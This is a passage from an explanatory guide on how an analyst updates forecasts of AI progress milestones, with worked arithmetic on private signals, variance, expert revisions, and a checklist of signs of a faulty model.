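1. Score the old forecast first. She works out what it implied for this measurement, including the measurement's noise, and records the log score.
2. Refit the trend to the whole series, starting from the original priors. If she uses last month's result as the prior and then fits all the data again, she counts every old measurement twice.
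3. Keep each expert's forecast together with the trend date that was public when the expert gave it.
4. Widen old forecasts. If the panel's median typically moves by a year every six months, she can add one squared year of variance per half-year. A forecast with a standard deviation of 3 years then has one of 3.3 after a year.
5. When an expert revises, replace the old forecast with the new one. Never keep both.
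6. Remove the time that has passed without the milestone, and publish the new forecast next to the old one.

The third step is easy to get wrong. The earlier expert gave half the weight to a trend date of 2028.7 and forecast 2030.5, so her private signal was 2032.3. If a new measurement moves the trend date to 2027.9, her private signal should stay at 2032.3. An analyst who recalculates it from the old forecast and the new trend date would get 2033.1, as if the expert had grown more sceptical because AI improved.

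The expert then revises her forecast. If she has only taken in the new measurement, her date moves to 2030.1, halfway between the new trend date of 2027.9 and her private signal of 2032.3. Removing the trend's contribution gives 2032.3 again, so her revision adds no evidence beyond the measurement. If she moves to 2029.5 instead, her private signal becomes 2031.1, and she has learned or reconsidered something else.

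If the trend has a standard deviation of 2 years and the forecast has one of 3, the combined date after the first kind of revision is 2028.4, with a standard deviation of 1.9 years. An analyst who adds the revised forecast as one more independent source would report a standard deviation of 1.6 years.

She can prepare for this by asking experts in advance how they would react. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters for the chance that AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029, and how various test results would change their answers. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise from 8% to 18%, while the experts' would barely move from 20%. Both groups agreed that better-than-human scores on the day-long tasks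 of RE-Bench would be weak evidence, since many already expected such scores. The panel was tiny, but the method is useful because the recorded answers help the analyst see how much of a later revision is a reaction to the result itself.

Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model put the recent speed-up in its progress at 1.7 times. METR's later figure of 1.9 is higher, Infobae explains, because it includes data from newer, unreleased models. The analyst should also treat this figure as an update that replaces the 1.7, not as confirmation of it.

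According to Zvi, before METR's report Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up. When such forecasters revise their dates within days of the report, the new dates mostly reflect the report itself. Once the analyst has included the speed-up in the trend's future pace, only the part of a revision that goes beyond the report should count as new information.

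Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing triggers for reassessment in advance, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. They warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. Fixed triggers also keep analysts from updating only when the news supports the view they prefer.

### Signs of a faulty model

Some faults show up before any milestone resolves, and others only after several have.

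- The range narrows each time the analyst adds an expert who cites the same chart.
- A source gets a negative weight, or the combined date lies outside the dates of all the sources.
- The trend and the panel are further apart than about twice $\sqrt{V_D}$. One of the variances is probably too small, or the two sources are dating different things. The combined range won't reveal this, because with fixed variances a normal model gives the same width whether the sources agree or differ by ten years.
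- Leaving out one AI model or one expert moves the median by more than the reported standard deviation.
- A measurement close to what the forecast predicted still moves the date by a lot.
- Outcomes fall on the same side of the median in several separate periods.
- Revisions keep going in the same direction. If the analyst can guess which way her next revision will go, she should make it now.
- The model beats the equal-weight average only on the milestones she used to choose its priors, or only because of a single year.
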